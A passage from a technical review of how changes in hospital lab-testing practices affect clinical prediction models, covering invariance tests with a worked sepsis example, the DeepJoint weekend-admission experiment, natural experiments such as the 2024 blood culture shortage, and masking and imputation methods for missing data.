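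Using the recorded result instead creates a different problem. If the analyst enters −1 for every untested patient, the recorded value also reveals whether anyone ordered the test. *Partial information decomposition* divides the information two sources provide about an outcome into parts that are unique to each source, shared by both, or available only from the combination. With this coding, every standard version of the method assigns no unique information to the order, whatever the hospital's ordering habits. If doctors order lactate when they suspect sepsis, the analysis will treat the predictive information from their suspicion as shared between "lactate" and "ordering", even if the measured levels predict nothing.

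Analysing only tested patients removes the order from the comparison, and filling the gaps makes the answer depend on the filling rule.

### The same biology with different death rates

The usual test of invariance compares patients with the same summary at different hospitals and asks whether

P(Y | R, H) = P(Y | R)

Shahin and colleagues prove that this equality holds if three conditions are all true.

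- *Biological invariance*: patients in the same true state have the same risk at every hospital.
- *Exclusion*: once we know the true state and the hospital, the test order and the summary say nothing more about the outcome.
- *Sufficiency*: patients with the same summary have the same mix of true states at every hospital.

The first condition, "biological invariance", depends on treatment as well as biology, because both affect risk. A hospital with better care can therefore violate it even if the disease is identical everywhere.

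A failed test shows that at least one condition is false, but not which one. In the paper's worked example, the summary is a flag for high risk of sepsis, and the outcome is death within 30 days. At both hospitals, here called North and South, the flag marks 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses higher death rates than those in most real groups of sepsis patients.

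| Per 1,000 patients | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 300 | 700 |
| Risk of death with sepsis | 80% | 80% |
| Risk of death without sepsis | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged patients | 340, of whom 270 have sepsis | 660, of whom 630 have sepsis |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 230 (67.6%) | 510 (77.3%) |
| Unflagged patients | 660, of whom 30 have sepsis | 340, of whom 70 have sepsis |
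| Deaths among unflagged patients | 150 (22.7%) | 110 (32.4%) |

Both flagged and unflagged patients die more often at South, by 9.6 percentage points in each group. Sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals, but it is more common at South, so a flag there is more likely to be correct (95% against 79%) and a patient without a flag is more likely to have sepsis. The hospitals have the same testing habits, so local practice doesn't explain the gap.

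A second explanation fits every count of flags and deaths in the table exactly. The flag could capture everything about a patient that matters for survival, and worse care at South could raise a flagged patient's risk of death from 67.6%, the risk at North, to 77.3%. The two explanations differ in what would happen if a patient moved between the hospitals. Under the first, a patient with sepsis would have the same risk at either hospital, but under the second, moving a flagged patient from North to South would raise the risk of death by 9.6 percentage points.

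A study would need about 340 flagged patients at each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A larger study would measure the gap more precisely but would still not show which explanation is right. Choosing the wrong one could cause harm, because if the hospitals serve different populations, researchers might mistake the effects of unequal care for a biological difference between those populations.

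With only two true states, such as sepsis and no sepsis, the relation between the summary and the outcome will differ between hospitals with the same biology whenever the state affects the outcome, the hospitals have different proportions of patients in each state, and the summary is imperfect. These conditions are common, so we should normally expect the relation to vary. With any finite number of states, exact agreement would require a numerical coincidence. Differences in testing habits are a plausible explanation for Pike's transfer results and for the indicators whose weights changed sign between Boston and Memphis, but the disagreement alone doesn't establish it.

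### How a passed test can mislead

The two hospitals in the example would agree if South had better care that lowered every patient's risk of death by 9.6 percentage points. South's death rate would then fall to 67.6% among flagged patients and 22.7% among unflagged patients, the same as at North. A researcher would see a stable relation between the flag and death and might attribute it to biology, even though any given patient would be safer at South.

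Here, South's sicker patients hide the benefit of its care. Shahin and colleagues prove that passing the test can be misleading even when neither hospital's patients are sicker. For example, an unrecorded trait might raise the risk of death at one hospital and lower it at another without changing either hospital's average.

Exact cancellation is unlikely, and the paper accepts that this favours the ordinary explanation when a test is passed. Coincidence becomes less plausible if many pairs of hospitals and many types of test agree. But the cancellation only has to be close enough to escape detection. If better care at South lowered every risk by 8 points instead of 9.6, the remaining gap would be 1.6 points, and a study would need roughly 13,000 flagged patients per hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

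This is consistent with the work by Peters and colleagues that started the search for invariance. They mainly consider cases with no hidden influences on the outcome, and they warn that invariance can fail if some direct causes are left out. They also show that several sets of inputs can pass a test for invariance, so the data identify at most the inputs common to all those sets. Hospital records leave out much of what affects survival, and a learned summary of those records leaves out more.

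Algorithms that search for invariance have further weaknesses. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that with too few training sites, a linear model can rely entirely on site-specific features and still outperform the best invariant model on those sites. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and predict worse in new settings than ordinary training.

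### Evidence from outside the comparison

Knowing how often the flag is wrong would help to explain the gap between North and South. If the flag makes errors at the same rate ε in patients with and without sepsis, and at both hospitals, the true share of patients with sepsis at each hospital is

(share flagged − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Unchanged biology could produce a gap among flagged patients of at most 2.9 points if the flag's error rate is 2%, 7.5 points if it is 5% and 16.0 points if it is 10%. To explain the observed gap of 9.6 points this way, the error rate would have to be at least about 6.3%. If experts reviewed a sample of patients and found that the flag was wrong only 2% of the time, different patients alone could not explain the gap. This check would require a careful review of charts at both hospitals, because the calculation assumes that the flag is equally accurate at each.

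Testing every patient removes the effect of selective ordering, but it doesn't by itself remove the effect of differences between the hospitals' patients. For that, the test must also capture everything about a patient's physiology that affects the outcome, and work the same way at every hospital. A perfect sepsis test given to everyone would show that 30% of patients at North and 70% at South had sepsis. It would also show that patients with sepsis died at the same rate at both hospitals, as did patients without it. No such test exists. Nearly every inpatient has a blood count, but it misses much of what determines survival.

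Two imperfect tests can replace the perfect one under certain conditions. There must be only two true states, the share of patients with sepsis must differ between the hospitals, and each test must have the same accuracy at both. Among patients with the same true state, the tests' errors must also be unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The six unknowns are then the share of patients with sepsis at each hospital and two error rates for each test. The patterns of positive and negative results provide six independent frequencies, three per hospital, which are just enough to estimate the unknowns because the case mix differs between the hospitals.

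The condition that errors be independent is hard to meet. Sepsis varies in severity, and two blood tests might both miss the mild cases, which are also the least likely to be fatal. Tests that rely on different biological signals would be better, but records can't prove that their errors are independent.

Measuring everyone can also harm patients. Larsson, Valadkhani and colleagues (2026), in *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, note that frequent sampling contributes to anaemia through blood loss, and that the Society of Critical Care Medicine recommends against daily laboratory tests in stable intensive-care patients. A single panel at admission would require much less blood than daily testing, but it would show only the patient's initial state. Their protocol for reduced testing keeps daily blood counts and creatinine, so some measurements can remain near-universal even when hospitals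 cut unnecessary tests.

Even a national rule may not lead to universal testing. In October 2015, the US government began requiring hospitals to report whether they followed a set of sepsis treatment steps that included measuring lactate. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. The share of patients tested for lactate within 24 hours rose from 61.9% before the rule to 77.9% afterwards. Testing was already increasing before the rule, so the date does not cleanly separate two testing policies.

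Randomised changes in testing provide a better comparison. In the WICH-ICU trial, 37 Swedish intensive-care units switch to less frequent testing on randomly assigned dates. Evaluators could compare models before and after each switch. *Re-Purposing the Ordering of Routine Laboratory Tests in Hospitalized Medical Patients (RePORT)* describes a similarly designed trial at 16 hospitals in British Columbia.

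Such trials are expensive and involve some risk. Larsson and colleagues planned a 13-month trial covering about 22,400 intensive care stays, with monthly monitoring of deaths. The trial is large enough to rule out a three-percentage-point increase in mortality (about 670 extra deaths), but not to rule out much smaller harms. The units count tests mainly during five-day periods, although the investigators will request detailed electronic records where available. Analysts would need those records to study how the new policy affects a prediction model.

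A randomised change in testing can show how the testing policy affects records and outcomes, but not directly whether two hospitals, such as North and South, have the same death rate for patients in the same true state. Shahin and colleagues suggest such a change as a potential source of evidence about mechanisms but prove no results about it.

### How general the result is

Rival explanations are easy to construct because the proofs place few restrictions on the hidden physiology or on how hospitals differ. Shahin and colleagues add hidden differences between patients to the second explanation for North and South without changing its fit to the data. This answers a clinician who might object that nobody believes a computer's flag captures everything relevant about a patient, as the explanation originally required. A stronger objection would use medical knowledge to rule out a difference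 in care large enough to produce the gap. This could settle a particular case, but the knowledge would have to come from outside the records.

The main results also assume that a summary is equally accurate at every hospital. This is probably false for real hospitals with different testing habits, but differences in accuracy would only add to the ambiguity. The exclusion condition is a more serious limit because treatment prompted by a test result violates it. Allowing for such treatment in the model would pose a different identification problem.

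The claim that exact agreement requires a coincidence has been proved only for a finite number of physiological states, not for continuous ones. The framework also considers each patient at a single point in time, so it doesn't use repeated measurements. The theorem addresses only whether the mechanism is exactly the same everywhere, and researchers may still be able to set useful bounds on how much it differs.

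### Accurate predictions without known causes

A model can predict well without the right explanation. A model fitted at South would predict a 77.3% risk for flagged patients, which is correct at South whether the cause is more sepsis or worse care.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, use differences between hospitals to improve predictions without claiming to find causes. They combined data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. Their method, *anchor regression*, minimises the ordinary squared error plus a penalty for each training database:

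(γ − 1) × number of observations × (average error in that database)²

If γ is 1, the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ more heavily penalizes predictions that are too high in one database and too low in another. The method does not assume that differences between databases affect the outcome only through the model's inputs, a strict assumption needed for causal conclusions.

In a version based on decision trees, the penalty reduced the squared error of creatinine predictions by about 1% in four of the databases and 3% in a Chinese children's hospital, when the models had no training data from the database being tested. Although these reductions are small, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match them in some databases. But the gains depend on choosing a good value of γ, which Londschien and colleagues found difficult without data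 from the new hospital.

Developers can also use medical knowledge to decide which relations a model should not depend on. *I-SPEC* (2020) describes a model for predicting death in intensive care, designed to withstand changes in practices such as the timing of laboratory tests. Its median AUROC was 0.83 at the training hospital, compared with 0.88 for an unrestricted model. At two other hospitals it did slightly better than the unrestricted model (0.87 against 0.86, and 0.82 against 0.80).

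The cause of the gap matters for prediction when conditions change. Suppose North begins to admit many more patients with sepsis, until 70% of its patients have it, as at South. If the gap came from different patients, the death rate among flagged patients at North will rise from 67.6% to 77.3%, and North's existing model will understate their risk. If the gap came from different care, the rate will stay at 67.6%, and the model will remain correct.

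## Weekend admissions as a test, and models that predict the observation process

Hospitals differ in their patients and treatments as well as their testing, which makes the effect of testing hard to isolate. A *natural experiment* can reduce this problem by using a change that nobody made for research, such as the drop in hospital staffing at weekends. If a hospital admits similar patients on Saturdays and Tuesdays but tests them differently, training a model on one group and evaluating it on the other shows how much it depends on testing habits. Jeanselme and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to evaluate *DeepJoint*, a neural network that predicts which tests staff will do next as well as how long a patient will survive.

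### One hospital, two parts of the week

MIMIC-III shifts admission dates but preserves the day of the week. Jeanselme and colleagues selected 31,692 adults who survived their first 24 hours in intensive care and had each of 21 common laboratory tests at least once in that time. They defined weekend admissions as those between 8 pm on Friday and 8 pm on Sunday, which gave 6,827 weekend patients and 24,865 weekday patients. The models used tests from the first 24 hours to predict survival after that period.

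Weekend patients who went on to do well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients. The investigators thought the availability of doctors and laboratories might explain this. Because every patient had all 21 tests, the experiment mainly concerns when staff did the tests and how often they repeated them. It can't show how a model performs when some patients never get a test.

The investigators trained two versions of each model, one on weekday patients and one on weekend patients, and tested both on the same weekend patients. They reduced the weekday training sample to the size of the weekend one, so neither version had more data. Training a model only on weekday patients and comparing its performance on the two groups could have been misleading, because 15.2% of the weekend patients died, compared with 12.7% of the weekday patients, and one group may be harder to rank by risk.

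Their measure, *transfer loss*, is the absolute difference between the two C-indices. For example, if the weekday version scores 0.68 on weekend patients and the weekend version scores 0.70, the transfer loss is 0.02. They also tested both versions on weekday patients. They held back a fifth of the patients for testing, so the weekend test group had about 1,370 patients, of whom about 210 died.

### How DeepJoint works

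Like GRU-D, DeepJoint uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the patient, h. DeepJoint's network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type that learns which old information to keep. At each encounter, it receives the latest value of each test, indicators of which tests staff have just done, and the time since the previous encounter.

Three smaller networks, called heads, use this summary to make different predictions.

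- The *timing head* predicts when staff will next test the patient. The probability that they do so within a time ε is 1 − exp(−I(h, ε)), where I is a network designed never to fall as ε grows. If I is 0.5 at 6 hours and 1.2 at 12 hours, the probabilities are 39% and 70%.
- The *test head* predicts which of the 21 tests staff will do at that next encounter, with a separate probability for each.
- The *survival head* turns the summary at the end of the first day into a score, S(h). The patient's risk of dying at any later moment is a baseline risk multiplied by exp(S(h)), so a score of 0.7 roughly doubles it.

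Training minimises a combined loss:

loss = (1 − α) × survival loss + α × (w₁ × timing loss + w₂ × test loss)

The survival loss falls when patients who die have higher scores than patients who outlive them. The other two losses fall when the model gives a higher probability to what staff did next. Jeanselme and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.3 for α, so the survival loss always had the most weight.

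The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and shift slightly towards whichever head has recently improved less. For example, if the timing loss has just fallen by 20% and the test loss by 2%, the weights become 0.48 and 0.52. In the last stage of training, the recurrent network stays fixed and only the heads continue to learn.

The extra heads are meant to stop the model from relying too heavily on accidental links between weekday testing and death, because the same summary has to support all three predictions. Predicting the next test may require the summary to capture what worries the doctors about the patient. But the extra heads also learn the habits of weekday staff, which change at the weekend, so they may not help the model transfer.

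### A theorem about very small changes

Jeanselme and colleagues support the design with a theorem from image recognition. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, studied *adversarial attacks*, which are changes to an image that are too small for people to notice but cause a network to make errors. They proved that if a network performs M tasks, the sensitivity of its average loss to a tiny change in the input is proportional to

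√((1 + (2/M) × Σ ρ) / M)

For each pair of tasks, ρ measures how similarly the two losses respond to a change in the input, and the sum runs over all pairs. With three unrelated tasks, the sensitivity is 58% of that for one task, because the effects on different tasks partly cancel. If every ρ is 0.5, the sensitivity is 82% of that for one task, and if every ρ is 1, the extra tasks don't reduce it.

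The proof assumes that the tasks' responses to a change follow the same distribution, that they average zero (as they should once training has converged), and that the change is vanishingly small. Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is unlikely to hold between medical settings, and they offer the theorem only as an intuition. Even skipping a single test changes an indicator from 1 to 0, which is too large a change to meet that assumption.

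The theorem also covers only the average loss across all tasks. A change in the record could make DeepJoint's survival predictions worse and its timing predictions better, leaving the average the same. The evidence that extra tasks protect a single task is experimental. When Mao and colleagues attacked only the main task, networks trained on additional tasks were up to 6 points better at marking out objects in an image. Those results make the approach plausible for hospital records but don't show that it works there.

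### Seven models compared

The investigators compared DeepJoint with six other models. All seven used the same type of survival network but received different information about the tests.

- *Last* uses only the latest value of each test.
- *Count* adds the number of times staff did each test.
- *Ignore* is an LSTM that reads the values in order, without intervals or missingness indicators.
- *Resample* is an LSTM that reads hourly averages.
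- *GRU-D* uses missingness indicators and gives older information less weight.
- *Feature* is an LSTM with the same inputs as DeepJoint, but it learns to predict only survival.

When all patients were split at random, the four models that used observation features had C-indices from 0.735 to 0.748, with Count the highest, and the other three had C-indices from 0.720 to 0.727. DeepJoint scored 0.739 and Feature 0.744, so predicting the next tests did not improve accuracy when testing habits stayed the same.

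The table shows the overall C-indices and transfer losses from the weekend experiment, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Weekend patients, weekday training | Weekend patients, weekend training | Transfer loss | Weekday patients, weekend training | Weekday patients, weekday training | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.011 (0.009) | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.004 (0.003) |
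| Feature | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.011 (0.009) | 0.708 | 0.721 | 0.013 (0.004) |
| GRU-D | 0.672 | 0.692 | 0.020 (0.012) | 0.719 | 0.715 | 0.004 (0.003) |
| Count | 0.687 | 0.703 | 0.017 (0.010) | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.010 (0.004) |
| Ignore | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.016 (0.012) | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.021 (0.005) |
| Resample | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.015 (0.011) | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.004 (0.003) |
| Last | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.015 (0.009) | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.009 (0.004) |

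Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the observation process makes models transfer worse, contrary to the common view that leaving it out is safer. They also conclude that DeepJoint transfers best.

### Does ignoring observation harm transfer?

The weekend results do not establish the first conclusion. The transfer losses range from 0.011 to 0.020, with standard deviations of about 0.01, so chance could explain the differences. The ranking also doesn't fit the conclusion well, because Count and GRU-D, which use observation features, had larger transfer losses than the three models that don't use them.

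The measure is also a problem because an absolute difference can't be negative, so chance alone will make the average transfer loss positive. DeepJoint had the same average C-index, 0.703, whether it learned from weekday or weekend patients, yet its transfer loss was 0.011. We would expect about that much if the true difference were zero and the measured difference had a standard deviation of 0.014.

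Improvements also count as transfer loss. For survival at 30 days, the weekday version of Ignore had a C-index of 0.639 on weekend patients, the highest of the seven transferred models. It outperformed the version trained on weekend patients (0.623), but its transfer loss was still 0.020.

The signed differences show that, on weekend patients, DeepJoint and Feature did at least as well with weekday training as with weekend training, while the other five models did 0.011 to 0.020 worse. The fall for Ignore was 0.013, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.015. The investigators would have needed roughly 14,000 weekend test patients, about ten times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

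These standard deviations do not include the variation that comes from training the same model again, because the investigators calculated them by resampling the predictions for the test patients. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares LSTMs for predicting kidney injury that differed only in their random starting point. Altering the time of day and the laboratory orders in the records changed some models' predictions more than others'. Retraining could therefore change the transfer losses in the table, and perhaps their ranking.

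The results on weekday patients are more precise because that test group was more than three times as large, and they support the authors' conclusions more strongly. Ignore's C-index was 0.022 lower when it was trained on weekend patients, and Feature's was 0.013 lower, while DeepJoint's was slightly higher. Feature and DeepJoint have the same inputs, so the difference between them is the best evidence that predicting the next tests helps a model transfer. However, Resample also transferred well, although it receives no observation features.

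A possible explanation is that Ignore still receives some information about the observation process. It takes one entry per encounter, so it can learn from the number of encounters. Resample takes one entry per hour, which hides most of that information. As in the vasopressor study, leaving out the inputs that describe testing may not remove the influence of testing.

The case for observation features is stronger when judged by accuracy after transfer, which matters more to a hospital than transfer loss. DeepJoint had the highest transferred C-index on both groups. The four models with observation features averaged 0.690 on weekend patients and 0.719 on weekday patients, compared with 0.670 and 0.706 for the other three. Leaving out observation features did not produce a more accurate model in this experiment. This may not hold for larger changes, since observation features gave no clear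 benefit when Pike moved models from Boston to eICU.

If extra tasks make a model more robust, one extra head should help somewhat and two should help more. On weekend patients, the transfer loss was 0.011 with no extra head, 0.013 with only the timing head, 0.015 with only the test head, and 0.011 with both. On weekday patients, the losses were 0.013, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.004, in the same order. The weekday results fit the theory better, but the timing head alone did as well as both heads.

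The closest thing to a replication is an earlier version of the same study, in which Jeanselme and colleagues (2022) used 30,834 MIMIC-III patients, 17 tests and a fourth head that predicted test values. To make the training samples equal in size, they repeated weekend patients instead of removing weekday ones, so the weekday models still learned from about three times as many different people. The weekday models did better than the weekend models in 22 of 27 comparisons on weekend patients, so the differences probably reflect the amount of data as well as any change in testing.

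The ranking in that study also depended on how far ahead the models predicted. For survival at one day, the C-index on weekend patients differed by 0.004 between the two versions of DeepJoint with observation features and by 0.060 between the two versions of Ignore. At 14 days, the difference was 0.034 for DeepJoint and 0.016 for Ignore. The one-day result is especially uncertain because the weekend test group probably included only about nine deaths in the first day.

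### Weekend patients are different patients

A larger study would estimate the transfer losses more precisely, but it would not show that testing caused them, because weekday and weekend patients also differ. *Examining the weekend effect across ICU performance metrics* (Faust, Feldman and Chawla, 2019) found that only 4% of planned admissions in MIMIC-III fell on a weekend. The study excluded these patients, but the remaining groups still differed. Surgical patients made up 24% of weekday admissions and 18% of weekend admissions, while trauma patients made up 10% and 14%, respectively.

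Jeanselme and colleagues list no exclusion of planned admissions, and the test counts in their data suggest that this matters. Ten of the 21 tests were more frequent at weekends, ten were less frequent, and one was about the same. The averages add up to about 43 results per weekday patient and 41 per weekend patient. Four tests (glucose, haemoglobin, haematocrit and pH) account for the whole drop. Their combined average fell from 12.5 results per patient to 9.5, while the combined average for the other 17 tests rose slightly.

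Blood gas machines often measure these four together, and staff use them repeatedly after major surgery. So fewer planned operations could explain the drop in testing just as well as fewer staff could. In that case, much of the experiment would compare surgical patients with other patients.

Treatment may differ too. Among emergency surgical patients with circulatory disease, Faust and colleagues found that 27% of those admitted at weekends died, compared with 12% of those admitted on weekdays. Staff had to reinsert the breathing tube within 48 hours of a planned removal in 19% of the weekend group and 11% of the weekday group. An observation shift, by definition, leaves the patients and their risks unchanged, and it does not seem safe to assume that either is the same at weekends as on weekdays.

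Studies elsewhere disagree about how much of the higher weekend death rate is due to weekend patients being sicker. Sun, Girling and colleagues (2018), in *Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions*, studied 163,128 admissions to a hospital in Birmingham, England. Among patients with a National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, the odds of death within 30 days were 7% higher for weekend admissions. Adjusting for the score reduced the difference to 2%.

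By contrast, *Weekends affect mortality risk and chance of discharge in critically ill patients*, a study of 119 Austrian intensive-care units, found that patients admitted at the weekend had a higher risk of death, even after adjusting for severity of illness. The risk of death in intensive care was 15% higher for Saturday admissions and 11% higher for Sunday admissions than for Wednesday admissions.

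In the Birmingham data, among patients who did not go to intensive care within 24 hours and had no early-warning score, 4.4% of weekend admissions died within 30 days, compared with 2.4% of weekday admissions. Among those with a score, weekend and weekday patients in the same score band had similar death rates. A prediction model that was trained only on weekday admissions and used missing scores as a predictor would predict little more than half the true risk for weekend patients without a score.

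This looks like an observation shift, but the patients may also have differed. More weekday patients went home on the day of admission, so many of the missing weekday scores may belong to people who left before staff had recorded a full set of vital signs.

Investigators could improve the weekend experiment by restricting it to emergency medical patients, or by matching weekend and weekday patients on diagnosis, treatment and severity. As a control, they could also train models on Monday and Wednesday admissions and evaluate them on Tuesday and Thursday admissions. Patient testing should differ little between those days, so the transfer losses would show how large a difference to expect from chance.

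### Other natural experiments

A sudden shortage can change testing without changing who comes to hospital. In June 2024, a national shortage of blood culture bottles began to affect American hospitals. Doctors use blood cultures to look for bacteria in the blood, and guidelines recommend taking two or three sets. *Outcomes Associated with the 2024 Blood Culture Shortage* (Ladines-Lim, Cressman and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical centre that allowed only one set per patient every 24 hours from 26 June to 23 December.

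To use the weekend design here, evaluators would train one model on patients from before the restriction and another on an equal number from during it. They would then test both on other patients from the restricted period. The two periods cover different seasons, so hospitals without a shortage would provide a useful comparison. If a model's performance changed only at hospitals with a shortage, the season would be an unlikely explanation. *Turning Crisis into Opportunity* (Green, Ryder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 129 of 202 respondents said their hospital had limited supplies of blood cultures and 65 said theirs was unaffected.

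Death would be a better outcome for this test than bloodstream infection, because staff detect bloodstream infections with the cultures themselves. *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction* links the restriction to fewer detected infections and a different mix of organisms.

These studies examined infections, patient outcomes and hospital policies, not prediction models. No published study seems to have tested a prediction model across the shortage.

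Jeanselme and colleagues propose two other natural experiments, based on the arrival of new doctors each July and on differences in clinicians' expertise. The table lists these and two more, with the main difficulty in interpreting each.

| Event | What changes in the record | What else could explain a change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| New doctors start in July | Which tests doctors order, and how often | New doctors may also treat patients differently |
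| Patients see a junior or a senior doctor | Ordering habits | Senior doctors may see sicker patients |
| A hospital adopts a new testing protocol | Which tests staff repeat | Treatment may change at the same time |
| A laboratory stops working for several hours | Results are late or missing | Staff may still find a way to test the sickest patients |

A laboratory outage would be a useful natural experiment because it stops tests for reasons unrelated to the patients. It resembles Pike's simulation, in which removing the last 12 hours of measurements most reduced the performance of models with observation features. But an outage of a few hours affects few patients, so evaluators would probably need to combine many outages.

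A comparison of junior and senior doctors is easier to interpret if patients are assigned to doctors by rota rather than by their condition. The July comparison requires records with real dates.

Software could create another useful change in protocol. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* describes models that identify tests likely to give a normal result, so that staff can avoid unnecessary ones. If a hospital followed such advice, a missing result would usually mean that the software had predicted a normal value. Evaluators could use the software's logs to find out why staff had skipped each test, which they can't usually do.

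Evaluators who can't wait for a suitable event can use existing data to look for a model's weaknesses. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a way for an outside reviewer, such as a regulator, to find test-ordering patterns under which a sepsis model is likely to perform poorly. The method uses 10,000 patients' records, which the developers had held back for evaluation, to estimate how accuracy changes as the analysis narrows to smaller parts of the data with less favourable ordering patterns. The results could prompt improvements to the model or a warning label. But the method can only reweight patterns that already occur in those records, so it could miss the effect of a policy unlike anything the hospital has tried.

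## Detecting and correcting a change in observation

A developer's options for handling a change in testing depend on how much information they have from the new setting. Before a model is used outside the hospital that supplied its data, the developer may know nothing about how other hospitals test their patients. Records from a new hospital provide the model's inputs immediately, but the outcomes only weeks or years later.

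### Training for unknown gaps

A developer who knows nothing about the new setting can still prepare a model for many patterns of missing tests. In *random masking*, the software hides a different random selection of recorded values at each step of training, and the model has to predict the outcome from the rest. (DeepJoint's extra prediction tasks, and fitting a model with missingness indicators but ignoring them at prediction, also need no data from the new setting.)

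Whether masking helps depends on how each hospital chooses which patients to test, as the earlier example of two hospitals shows. Doctors at Hospital A test patients who look ill, and the 740 untested patients have a risk of 5.9%. If the developer randomly hides half of the 260 test results, another 130 patients appear untested, and 38 of them have the outcome. The model can't distinguish these patients from those who were never tested, so it learns a risk of 82 in 870, or 9.4%, for a missing result. That is closer to the true 12% at Hospital B, which tests at random, but too high for Hospital A. Masking would also make predictions worse at a third hospital where doctors were even better than A's at spotting severe illness, because untested patients there would have an even lower risk. If A had also tested at random, masking would cause no such error, because untested patients would have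 a 12% risk with or without it.

Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, combine masking with a rule about consistency. Their network makes two predictions for each training record, one from the record as it stands and one after the software has hidden about a fifth of the inputs. Training minimises

loss = L₁ + 15 × L₂ + 15 × L₃

where L₁ and L₂ are the log losses of the two predictions. L₃ applies only when the network is at least 95% confident in its prediction from the fuller record, and it rises if the prediction from the masked record disagrees.

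The method was tested on ten public datasets, with values deliberately removed from the training data, the test data or both. The table shows average AUROCs when the values were missing at random.

| Values missing in training data | Values missing in test data | MIRRAMS | Best of eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.919 | 0.912 |
| None | 30% | 0.876 | 0.840 |
| 15% | None | 0.901 | 0.903 |
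| 15% | 30% | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.871 | 0.862 |

The advantage is largest when the training data are complete, which hospital records almost never are. With 15% of the training values missing, the advantage shrinks to 0.012 on sparser test data and disappears on complete data. The comparison also covers only ranking, and L₃ could harm calibration. If a lactate result raises the network's predicted probability of an outcome to 95%, that probability should be lower when the result is missing, but L₃ discourages this change.

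Lee and colleagues' method can be run whatever the reason values are missing, and they emphasise that they make no assumption about that reason. However, their theory requires the masked training data to resemble the data in the new setting, and random masking can't reproduce a doctor's choice of whom to test.

Random masking also does not imitate a hospital that lacks a whole group of tests. *SHIFT* (2026) applies it to models that predict cancer survival from genetic tests, and acknowledges that the real differences may follow fixed institutional patterns. A developer who expects such differences could hide whole panels of tests, or every result from the night shift. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that, before a model goes into use, developers train it under one measurement policy, test it under another, and report the results for each pattern of missing data, including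 the worst.

### Redesigning the network or the imputation

Some methods for unknown gaps do not add masks. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift*, proposed StableMiss, which they believed was the first method for this problem. StableMiss uses a second network to set the weights of the prediction network based on the pattern of gaps, instead of fitting a separate model to each pattern. For example, if two inputs always have the same value and their correct weights are 2 and 3, the weight of the first input should rise to 5 when the second is missing. The second network can learn this adjustment.

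Many versions of the second network may fit the training data equally well and differ only on patterns of missing values that are rare there. For example, if staff nearly always order two tests together, the data provide little evidence about how to handle a record with only one. StableMiss reweights the training records to make the gaps and the values as nearly uncorrelated as possible. This can give rare combinations more influence, but it can't add combinations that are absent from the training data.

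In simulations with half of the training values missing, Zhu and colleagues measured how far each method's error exceeded the lowest possible error. When the share of missing values changed, this excess was 31% to 44% lower for StableMiss than for the next best method. They used no clinical data, and their only natural shift came from road traffic in Chengdu, where the share of missing speeds fell from 37% in the first half of 2018 to 23% in the second. On these data, StableMiss had a typical error of 11.8 km/h, against 14.0 km/h for the next best method.

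Rockenschaub and colleagues modified NeuMiss, the network that came second to StableMiss in those simulations. NeuMiss applies steps learned from incomplete records to every record, even a complete one. After training with half the values missing, it repeatedly did worse on complete data than predicting the average for everyone. The modified version, NeuMISE, uses the learned steps only to fill in missing values and leaves recorded values unchanged.

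One simulation study trained models on 100,000 records with 50 inputs and half the input values missing, then tested them with a quarter missing or none. NeuMISE stayed closest to the best possible prediction. It did less well when more values were missing in testing than in training, whereas some imputation methods predicted better on data with 50% missing if they had been trained with 25% missing rather than 50%. A developer choosing between these methods would therefore need to guess whether the new hospital tests patients more or less often than the original one.

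When the gaps in the data depended on the outcome, two of the methods that could exploit this beat even the best model for complete data, as long as the pattern of gaps stayed the same. After the pattern shifted, they often did worse than predicting the average. NeuMISE was more robust but still performed poorly, while two forms of multiple imputation were the least accurate before the shift but kept their accuracy after it. A developer who chose the most accurate method on the original data would have picked one that predicted poorly after the shift. The study also used inputs from real US birth records, but with simulated outcomes and gaps.

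Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, started with an ordinary imputed value and learned a correction that improves the final prediction, with a penalty for moving far from that value. This approach was reasonable because the methods that filled gaps most accurately were only slightly more likely to predict well (rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.32).

The method was tested on 36 datasets, five of them medical, with artificial gaps in the data. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best ordinary imputation method in each case.

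| Missing in training data | Missing in test data | Average difference in accuracy | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −0.015 | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +0.124 | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +0.087 | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −0.015 | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +0.143 | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +0.106 | 82% |

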